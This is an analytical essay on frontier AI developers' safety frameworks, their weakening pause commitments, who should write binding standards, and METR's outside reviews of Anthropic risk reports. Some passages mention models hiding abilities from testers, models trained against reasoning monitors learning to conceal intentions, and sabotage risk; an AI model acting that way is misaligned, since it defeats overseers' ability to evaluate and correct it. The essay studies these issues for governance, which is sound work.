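Other criticisms apply less today. Collman and colleagues criticised Anthropic for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough, and for treating an AI system that subverts its operators' goals as a future risk. Google DeepMind's framework now covers both harmful manipulation and misalignment, and OpenAI's requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, though these additions may not be sufficient.

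The critics also object to frameworks that treat a test result as a model's true ability. A test can show that a model can do something, but when a model fails, it may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough or that the model hid its ability. Revising a framework cannot remove this problem entirely, because it follows from how testing works. Some developers take it seriously. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for explaining how it tries to draw out a model's full ability, although five companies scored 0%.

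Companies might reply that any estimate of total risk would be a guess and that critics would attack it. Collman and colleagues say this is largely the reason to publish one, because people can examine and correct a public guess. An auditor could then check whether the company had followed its own estimation process and stopped when the estimate passed its limit, but would struggle to show that the estimate was right. The case for a stated limit is therefore stronger than the case for relying on any particular estimate. It also does not depend on Collman and colleagues' view that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, which many developers would reject.

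### Two disputes over wording

A demanding rule is of little use to an auditor if the company and its critics can read it differently. The disputes over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Deep Think update, both from February 2026, show how this happens. The main account comes from Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to and violations of AI companies' safety policies.

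OpenAI said in its defence that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. But it also said that it had no robust way to test for that kind of autonomy. An auditor who accepted OpenAI's reading therefore could not say with any confidence whether the company had complied.

The safety report OpenAI published with the model did not resolve the ambiguity. In the introduction, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with the High rating, but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Clearer wording would settle which reading is correct. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the company would also need either a reliable test for autonomy or a rule that the safeguards apply until it can rule autonomy out.

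Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google first said that its earlier evaluations covered the Deep Think update. This answer relied on its statement that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model. But a week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that users therefore had access to an unannounced model for a week.

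The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. If the further evaluations that Google later mentioned took place before the launch, the company may have kept its promise but not published the results. The wording Gallagher quotes does not specify how large an increase counts as "material", and the dispute was also about whether the update was a new model. Google could fix the first problem by naming a test and a margin, and the second by stating publicly which model each product uses.

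Such disputes could arise even if a rule set a number. xAI's limit on dishonesty specified a test and a maximum score, but the company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A checkable rule therefore has to specify which systems it covers as well as what they must not do.

Developers can write precise rules. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is reached when a model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. SaferAI gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy 100% for specifying how often the company would test its models, because the policy tied the schedule to both elapsed time and computing power. But eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their danger thresholds. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to an attacker) without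 saying how much help is meaningful.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the most important test of stability because Gallagher considers its earlier versions the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. Anthropic's central promise in those versions was to pause if safeguards fell short, but the company weakened that promise in stages.

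| Version | Position on pausing |
|---|---|
| Original policy, 2023 | Anthropic would pause if it lacked the required safeguards, and would manage its finances so that it could afford to |
| Version 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic would still pause, but had dropped the promise to plan for it. It might also lower the required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent protection |
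| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promised to pause on its own |
| Clarification, April 2026 | Anthropic could still choose to pause when the policy did not require it |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy changed less than some accounts suggest, because version 2.2 already let Anthropic adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor's behaviour. If it did so, Anthropic said it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. By version 3.4, the policy relied heavily on regular risk reports and a yearly outside review of procedure.

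Defenders can present the change as a lesson from practice. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If staff had found that a model crossed a threshold, the policy could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But a company may be less willing to look for dangers if finding one would hurt its business, and Anthropic could only have learned how strong that pressure was by operating under the policy.

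The other reading is that Anthropic abandoned its commitment when keeping it became a commercial disadvantage. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", which fits this prediction fairly well.

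Both readings seem partly right. Karnofsky describes a real flaw in the old policy, but Anthropic could have addressed it and kept the promise to pause by letting an outside body, rather than the people under pressure, decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Kaplan's reason, competition, has no bearing on whether a pause is the right response to a dangerous model. Under the new policy, outsiders get regular accounts of Anthropic's risks, from which they may learn more than from a conditional promise that the company never had to act on. But auditors can no longer hold Anthropic to a unilateral promise to pause.

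SaferAI credits Anthropic with publicly explaining version 3.0 of its framework at length, and contrasts this with revisions by Google DeepMind and xAI that loosened several commitments without clear justification.

Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The revised version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces three named councils that had a role in decisions with an "appropriate governance function", so an auditor can no longer check whether the right council was involved. These changes make the framework harder to enforce, although Google's was the only one of the twelve frameworks to cover all four areas of risk that SaferAI looked for.

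xAI's draft of February 2025 said that the company would immediately notify law enforcement in certain cases, and that outside testers would try to break its safeguards. In the final version, published that August, it "may" notify law enforcement, and the commitment to outside testing of safeguards is gone. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. Grok 4, which it had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity. Without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI had found the thresholds badly designed or was avoiding their consequences.

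### The July 2026 safety index

These revisions were part of a wider pattern. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an NPR item carried by Iowa Public Radio on 7 July, described an outside review which found that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The review was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's index, which came out that week and reported the same finding.

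The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

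Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic and OpenAI did slightly better on safety frameworks alone, with a B- and a C+. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F for frameworks. Neither has published a full framework for a compliance auditor to work from, and the institute recommends that both do so.

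The main finding on stability is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger levels. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, says that Anthropic will now consider such a pause only if its competitors pause too, that OpenAI has attached similar conditions, and that Google DeepMind and Meta have dropped their pledges entirely. Meta had earlier shared SaferAI's highest score for committing to halt, 50%, with three other companies, so its score now looks out of date.

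The index has some of the same limits as SaferAI's assessment, and the two are not fully independent. For the section on frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own panel did the grading. The institute relied mostly on public information and had to assume that companies' official reports were true. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, which makes the overall grades harder to check than SaferAI's scores.

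The institute is not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safety controls. These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

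The revisions support the claim that companies no longer promise to stop on their own. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, went beyond that evidence when he said, in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these proposals would take effect only if several companies in several countries stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

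The panel wants each company to restore an unconditional promise to pause. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped, because a company that stopped alone would lose its business to competitors. Tegmark thinks the only way out is binding safety standards for everyone.

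## Whether only leading developers can write the standards now

Defenders of the current arrangement say that, for now, only the leading developers know enough to write good binding standards for every company. They conclude that an auditor who refused to use developers' frameworks would have little else to audit against.

### The argument from expertise

Developers learn about new dangers first, because a model exists inside the company before outsiders can use it. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. By May it had added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes this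 episode alongside similar warnings from OpenAI and Google. Few outsiders could have made such a forecast about a model still in development. Developers also see failures in internal testing that may never become public.

Safeguards depend on how a company builds and releases its systems. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and cut off users who abuse it. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, loses that control because anyone can run a copy elsewhere. A rule that works well for models run on the developer's servers may therefore do nothing for models with published weights.

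A rule that looks sensible can even make a model more dangerous. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of misbehaviour. A regulator might require developers to train each model until the monitor finds nothing wrong. But Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI research suggesting that models trained this way may learn to hide their intentions. If so, the rule would produce models that pass the check but are harder to supervise. OpenAI could discover this because it could run training experiments.

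Another difficulty is that formal standards often take years to agree on, while a test that challenges today's models may be too easy for next year's. If a law or contract cites an early standard, companies hire staff and design procedures to meet it, which gives them a reason to resist a better one. Letting several developers write, publish and revise their own frameworks avoids committing everyone to the same early mistake.

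### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

California's policy rests on a more moderate version of this argument. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and asked the leaders of three research institutions for advice on what to do instead. Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting report the following June. They took no position on any particular bill, but recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which policymakers draw on developers' expertise and make sure outsiders can check the developers' claims.

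They accept that frontier AI developers know the most about what their models can do and how they might fail, but write that developers alone are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", especially its harms. Many harms appear only when large numbers of people use a system. Thousands of outside researchers, with different backgrounds and no commercial tie to the developer, can find problems that a company's own staff would miss.

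The oil industry shows that being best informed about a risk does not make a company the best judge of what to do about it. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. It had real expertise but also a reason to misrepresent what it knew. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI developers have the same motives.

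Their history of the internet complicates the worry about premature standards, because the damage came from early design choices that nobody corrected in time, not from a bad safety standard imposed too early. The internet's designers built its early protocols for a small community of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student's program, meant only to count the machines online, spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but left the underlying weaknesses in place. By the time commercial networks had grown up around them, the chance to secure the protocols had passed.

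Developers' frameworks can become entrenched in the same way. Lawmakers in several states have already built on them, and auditors are about to organise their work around them. The danger of entrenching bad practice is therefore a reason to make any standard easy to revise, not a reason to prefer standards written by developers.

The "trust but verify" approach also gives outsiders a larger role in writing the standards than its name suggests. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to set clear standards for what companies must disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who set out in November 2026 how to put the approach into practice, say California itself must decide, among other things, how detailed developers' frameworks should be. They expect these early choices to shape how the state manages risk for years, and say SB 53 should not be the final step.

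### Information, skill and authority

The argument from expertise conflates having the relevant information, having the skill to write a standard, and having the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. The claim that only developers can write the standards is much stronger when it rests on information than when it rests on skill or authority.

Outsiders do lack information. An outside tester usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, but this almost never happens. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a paper by thirty researchers, led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, who know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator readable weights to keep the evaluator's test secret. In August 2026 they reported on a way of running tests that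 is meant to protect both sides' secrets. They tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, so they have not yet shown that it works on the most capable systems.

But much of this gap exists because companies choose not to share. In 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave major developers an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. Bommasani and colleagues also report that some companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, so researchers who found flaws risked losing access or being sued. A company that withholds information cannot fairly cite outsiders' ignorance as a reason to let it write the standards. Anthropic has begun giving METR employee-like access, which shows that a developer can share far more when it wants to.

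No developer has all the information either. Each knows its own systems much better than its competitors'. An outside body with access to several companies could compare their incidents and notice that the same safeguard keeps failing, a pattern no company could see alone. Governments also hold secrets about weapons and hostile groups. Developers may therefore lack the data or expertise to test for highly specialised or classified dangers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

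People outside the leading developers also have skills needed to write standards. Developers employ many of the people who know how to draw out a model's full ability or build filters that attackers struggle to evade. But writing a standard also takes experience with risk limits, internal controls and audits, which is common in other industries. SaferAI's scores suggest that developers would benefit most from that experience in governance.

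Even the leading developers seem to look outside their own companies for technical skill. According to Li Jia (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint standards body whose possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. Christiano also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he is not entirely an outsider.

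Some of the necessary skill may not exist anywhere. If nobody can yet estimate the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, developers can't claim to know it any better than anyone else. In that case, it makes sense to fund research and state the uncertainty in the standard.

Technical knowledge does not give anyone the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. A hypothetical calculation shows why. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion and bring customers $2 billion in benefits, but might cause a disaster costing $100 billion, of which the developer would bear a tenth through lawsuits and lost business. Assume also that everyone agrees on the probability of the disaster and compares expected gains with expected losses.

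| Who is deciding | Gain from release | Loss if disaster strikes | Highest acceptable probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, counting only its own gains and losses | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Someone counting everyone's gains and losses | $3 billion | $100 billion | 3% |

If the agreed probability is 5%, the developer would release the model and the public would be worse off, even though nobody had lied or miscalculated. The two limits differ only because the developer gets a third of the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm. Making the developer liable for more of the harm would bring the limits closer together, but better knowledge of the model would not.

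Real decisions are harder, because people disagree about probabilities and about whether mass death can be weighed against money. Those disagreements give the people exposed to the risk a stronger claim to be heard. Many of them are not customers of any AI company and cannot opt out.

Developers would still need to help apply a limit that someone else had set. A government might decide that a 3% chance of disaster is far too high and that one in a million is tolerable. An auditor cannot check a model against one in a million, so somebody has to specify which capabilities and safeguards would keep the risk below that level. Answering that technical question requires developers' evidence.

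### What outsiders have already written

Outsiders began writing about the content of safety frameworks very early. Before the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government had proposed 42 safety practices for AI companies, including seven for safety frameworks, and researchers used the list to assess companies' statements. OpenAI did not publish its first framework until that December. METR, which did much to popularise safety frameworks, also set out five components each should have.

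In 2024, when only four companies had published frameworks, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* offered a fuller standard. It has seven criteria, with 21 indicators that make them more specific, and graders mark each criterion from A to F. The criteria fall under three headings: whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can assess those two things.

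The rubric covers adequacy. To judge a framework's credibility, graders look for a clear causal explanation of how its tests and safeguards would keep risk acceptable, empirical evidence for that explanation, and agreement among experts. They judge its robustness by whether the company leaves safety margins, uses several independent safeguards, looks for ways the framework could fail, and keeps it up to date. Graders can judge current practice inadequate. Under the rubric, for instance, an ideal framework might rule out training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

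The rubric's creators could write all this without access to any unreleased model, but they had to leave gaps. The rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company with a poor grade may not know what to write instead. Many criteria call for judgement, so two graders could reach different marks. The creators acknowledge that scientific evidence for a safeguard will often not exist yet. For the most thorough grading, they recommend an audit, in which a third party sees confidential information and speaks to key staff.

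The creators left the level of acceptable risk to developers for a different reason: no universal standard existed, so each developer was setting its own. They did have to define a catastrophe, and chose 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. Any author would face the same difficulty, and coming from a developer does not make OpenAI's definition of severe harm any less arbitrary.

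The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a much larger test of whether outsiders can write a standard. The European Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. More than 1,000 participants contributed, including academics, civil society groups and companies. Developers commented on successive drafts and had their own workshops with the experts, which some civil society groups criticised as privileged access. The experts finished in July 2025, about ten months after the first plenary meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

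The code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must assess: large cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company can no longer leave one out just because its own framework does not mention it. The code also specifies what a framework must contain, when the company must update it, and what kinds of evidence it should collect. But the experts let each company decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as it defines its own measurable tiers of risk and justifies its choice.

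That is a substantial concession, and developers' superior knowledge justifies only part of it. A company may well know best which test result indicates that a model can help build a weapon. But a developer has no democratic mandate to decide how many additional deaths society should risk in return for a useful product, and neither did the thirteen appointed experts.

Ten months is fast for a document with a thousand contributors, though slow compared with the pace of AI development. That speed weakens the claim that outsiders cannot keep up, at least for the parts of a standard that change slowly, such as who must approve a release. Developers' help matters more for test questions and capability thresholds, which go out of date quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models itself but still plans to write its technical best practice with developers.

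### Possible authors compared

At least some heads of the leading companies would let others help write the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a July survey of their positions, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all favoured outside testing before release and a body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems. The current disagreement is over who would control such a body.

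| Author | Information | Skill | Authority over acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | Full, but only about its own systems | Strong in engineering, weaker in risk governance | Weak, because others bear most of the harm |
| Industry body | Whatever its members agree to share | Strong, and able to pool lessons | Weak, unless a government oversees it |
| Independent experts | Limited by the access they receive | Strong in methods, thinner on training and deployment | Only what a government gives them |
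| Government | Can demand information by law and holds classified intelligence | Uneven, because companies can pay more | Strong, because voters can remove it |

A developer that writes the standards alone can fit them to its systems and fix a bad rule within days, but it can remove a good rule just as quickly, as the retreat from promises to pause has shown. Competition between companies might expose weak rules, since customers and journalists can compare frameworks, but it also puts any company whose rules block a release at a disadvantage.

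Independent experts have less to gain from a lenient standard. Their main weakness is that developers control their access and can favour the experts they find agreeable. Some experts also go on to work for developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report and later worked on the Carnegie Endowment's sequel, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the sequel, has joined OpenAI. Both did the work before they moved, so the moves are not evidence of bias, but they do show that the pool of experts is small and that someone drafting a standard may expect to work for the companies it covers.

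Governments have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would include the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the intelligence services. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The levels would be based on how the United States already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

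The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen is in its freezer, whereas a developer may not know what a model can do until months after training it. Agencies could set the hazard levels and still depend on developers to say which level a model has reached. Six months also looks optimistic, and politics can stop the work before it begins. Li Jia reports that the White House drafted an order to create a public-private AI regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

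An industry body can pool what its members know. The Frontier Model Forum already does this for outside testing, although its members differ in aims and methods. But a body that decides by consensus will struggle to adopt a rule that an influential member cannot meet.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis proposed something stronger, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

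The proposal treats developers' expertise as a temporary advantage. The body would write its first tests in consultation with developers and revise them perhaps every quarter. Later it would gain the technical capacity to write its own tests, and would keep the questions secret so that companies could not train their models to pass. Hassabis's plan contradicts the strong claim that only developers can write the standards, but supports the weaker claim that outsiders need developers' help to start. However, the plan is mostly about testing models. Hassabis wanted the body only to encourage good practice in how developers run their organisations, which is much of what an auditor examines.

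The plan that emerged in September covers more of an auditor's work but is under less public control. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Li Jia, it would set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary safety commitments, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would also test models itself, partly because CAISI already does some of that work.

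Auditors badly need a common interpretation of promises such as "significant effort", and specifying how companies should carry out their commitments would provide one. The same three companies would then influence their own promises, the interpretation of those promises and the list of people qualified to check them.

In the FINRA model, government oversight limits this conflict of interest. The firms that FINRA regulates pay for it, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it (SiliconANGLE). According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies had wanted federal oversight too, and the plan did not yet specify any enforcement powers. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside evaluation may end up "as a checkbox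 exercise" without measurement standards and an obligation to fix what evaluators find.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian competitor Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial interest in this dispute, but his concern is reasonable, because a standard that only the richest companies can afford to meet would shield them from competition as well as protect the public. Hassabis's plan would reduce the problem by exempting models below the frontier, although the body would also decide which models count as frontier models.

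Adding other authors would help with both problems. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that government and civil society help write the standards under a similar offer that AI executives made to the G7 governments. Developers could then supply evidence and draft the technical tests, while a public authority set the limit on risk and decided when the drafts were good enough. Without such an authority, the companies that pay for the standards body would also decide when it no longer needs their help to write the tests.

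## Audits that also judge whether the framework is good enough

Without waiting for a better standard, auditors can use a single audit to check whether a developer follows its framework and to judge whether the framework, and the reasoning behind the developer's decisions, is good enough. This would make the complaint that developers write their own criteria much weaker. But the auditors would have to defend their own judgement, often with no agreed standard to cite, so it would matter even more who chose them and who paid them.

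### A wider definition

Brundage and colleagues propose a broad definition of frontier AI auditing, in which auditors check compliance and judge adequacy against regulation and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. The audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Such an audit could fault a company for a risk that its framework leaves out. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, does not track addiction.

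Best practice is the least settled of the three criteria and the only one that neither the company nor a lawmaker writes. If it means what the best companies already do, an audit against it cannot show that the whole industry is doing too little. Under SaferAI's scoring, for example, a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would still have reached only 54% of the benchmark. Brundage and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting auditors define their own measures and criteria. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which do this kind of work or could, so some of them may gain from a broad role for auditors.

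Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how far an auditor has to take the company's word.

| Level | Access and trust | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in single systems | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
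| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | Findings across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Does not depend on the company's honesty | As at AAL-3, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

A higher assurance level makes a finding more trustworthy but does not improve the criterion behind it. Suppose a framework requires a company to test its models for dangerous abilities once a year. An auditor at AAL-4 could establish almost beyond doubt that the company had run every test and hidden nothing, but annual testing might still be far too infrequent. A biosecurity expert with only AAL-1 access, on the other hand, might see that a safeguard is too weak just by reading the company's description of it.

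### Checking a result and testing it another way

Outside assessors can also differ in how much they rely on the developer's methods. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which assessors examine the developer's own work, from robustness assessments, in which they test the same safety claim with methods they choose themselves.

A developer might conclude that its model is incapable of a serious cyberattack because the model failed a set of hacking puzzles. An assessor could check this conclusion by rerunning the puzzles, which might expose a scoring error or show that small changes in wording produce very different results. The assessor could also review the method, asking whether the puzzles measure the skills an attacker needs or only skill at puzzles. Finally, the assessor could follow the developer's reasoning from the scores to the decision to release the model, looking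 for unstated assumptions or for places where the developer treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

For a robustness assessment, the assessor would set aside the puzzles and perhaps test the model on a realistic practice network. This can reveal a danger the developer never thought to test for. But the Forum notes that the field has no technical standards for such tests, so two assessors may design different ones and get results that are hard to compare. Confirmation is more uniform because everyone starts from the same tests, but it misses any danger those tests miss.

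An adequacy review needs both a close reading of the developer's argument and independent testing. The reading shows whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, and the testing shows whether the conclusion is true. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that the two answers can differ widely.

### What Anthropic's policy promises

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic sometimes has to let outsiders review its risk reports. Unlike the yearly check of procedure, this review allows them to dispute the company's conclusions about risk. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

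A full review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not tell whether to agree with the report. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because AI now does much of the research, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. A model that could help build a biological weapon but did little for AI research would therefore not require a full review.

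Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed this line. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the company's board, has been able to request a review. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust has to approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, which excludes teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

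Reviewers receive the report with only legally required redactions. Each section must go to at least one reviewer, but Anthropic may divide the sections among several organisations, so no outsider has to see how the whole argument fits together. Reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They also state any disagreement with key claims, suggest how Anthropic could reduce the risk, and say whether the redactions in the public version were justified.

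Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not disclose confidential information, but can otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The reviewers cannot block Anthropic's decisions. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the policy does not require Anthropic to send reviewers the report until both have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before its board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. For now, a damning review would put pressure on the company only after the two executives had decided.

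### A survey of sixteen employees

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times without waiting for the compulsory process to apply. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), covered the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

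METR's May 2026 review contains the clearest disagreement. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

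Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either misunderstood the threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. When METR asked for details, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

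In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up conversation, and one had not answered. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Besides the miscount, which affected one answer, the survey had design problems. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous result could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting staff give any percentage. Anthropic had also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, which can bias a result even when the questions are gentle. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, although it received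 only summaries of them.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that a model unable to fully automate research posed little risk of this kind. METR replied that AI systems might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction. That would not be full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enormously.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field. If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion.

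An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had gathered evidence and published its reasoning could have passed this report. METR was free to judge the evidence and so could call it inadequate. METR's agreement rested on what it and the public had learned about the model, which shows the value of testing a claim independently. A reviewer working before release could not have drawn on months of public use and would have had to ask Anthropic for much more information.

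METR formally started the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, about nine weeks later. That is roughly twice the time Anthropic's policy asks for in a compulsory review, and METR had covered only one section of the report.

### A threshold too close to call

METR next disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then.

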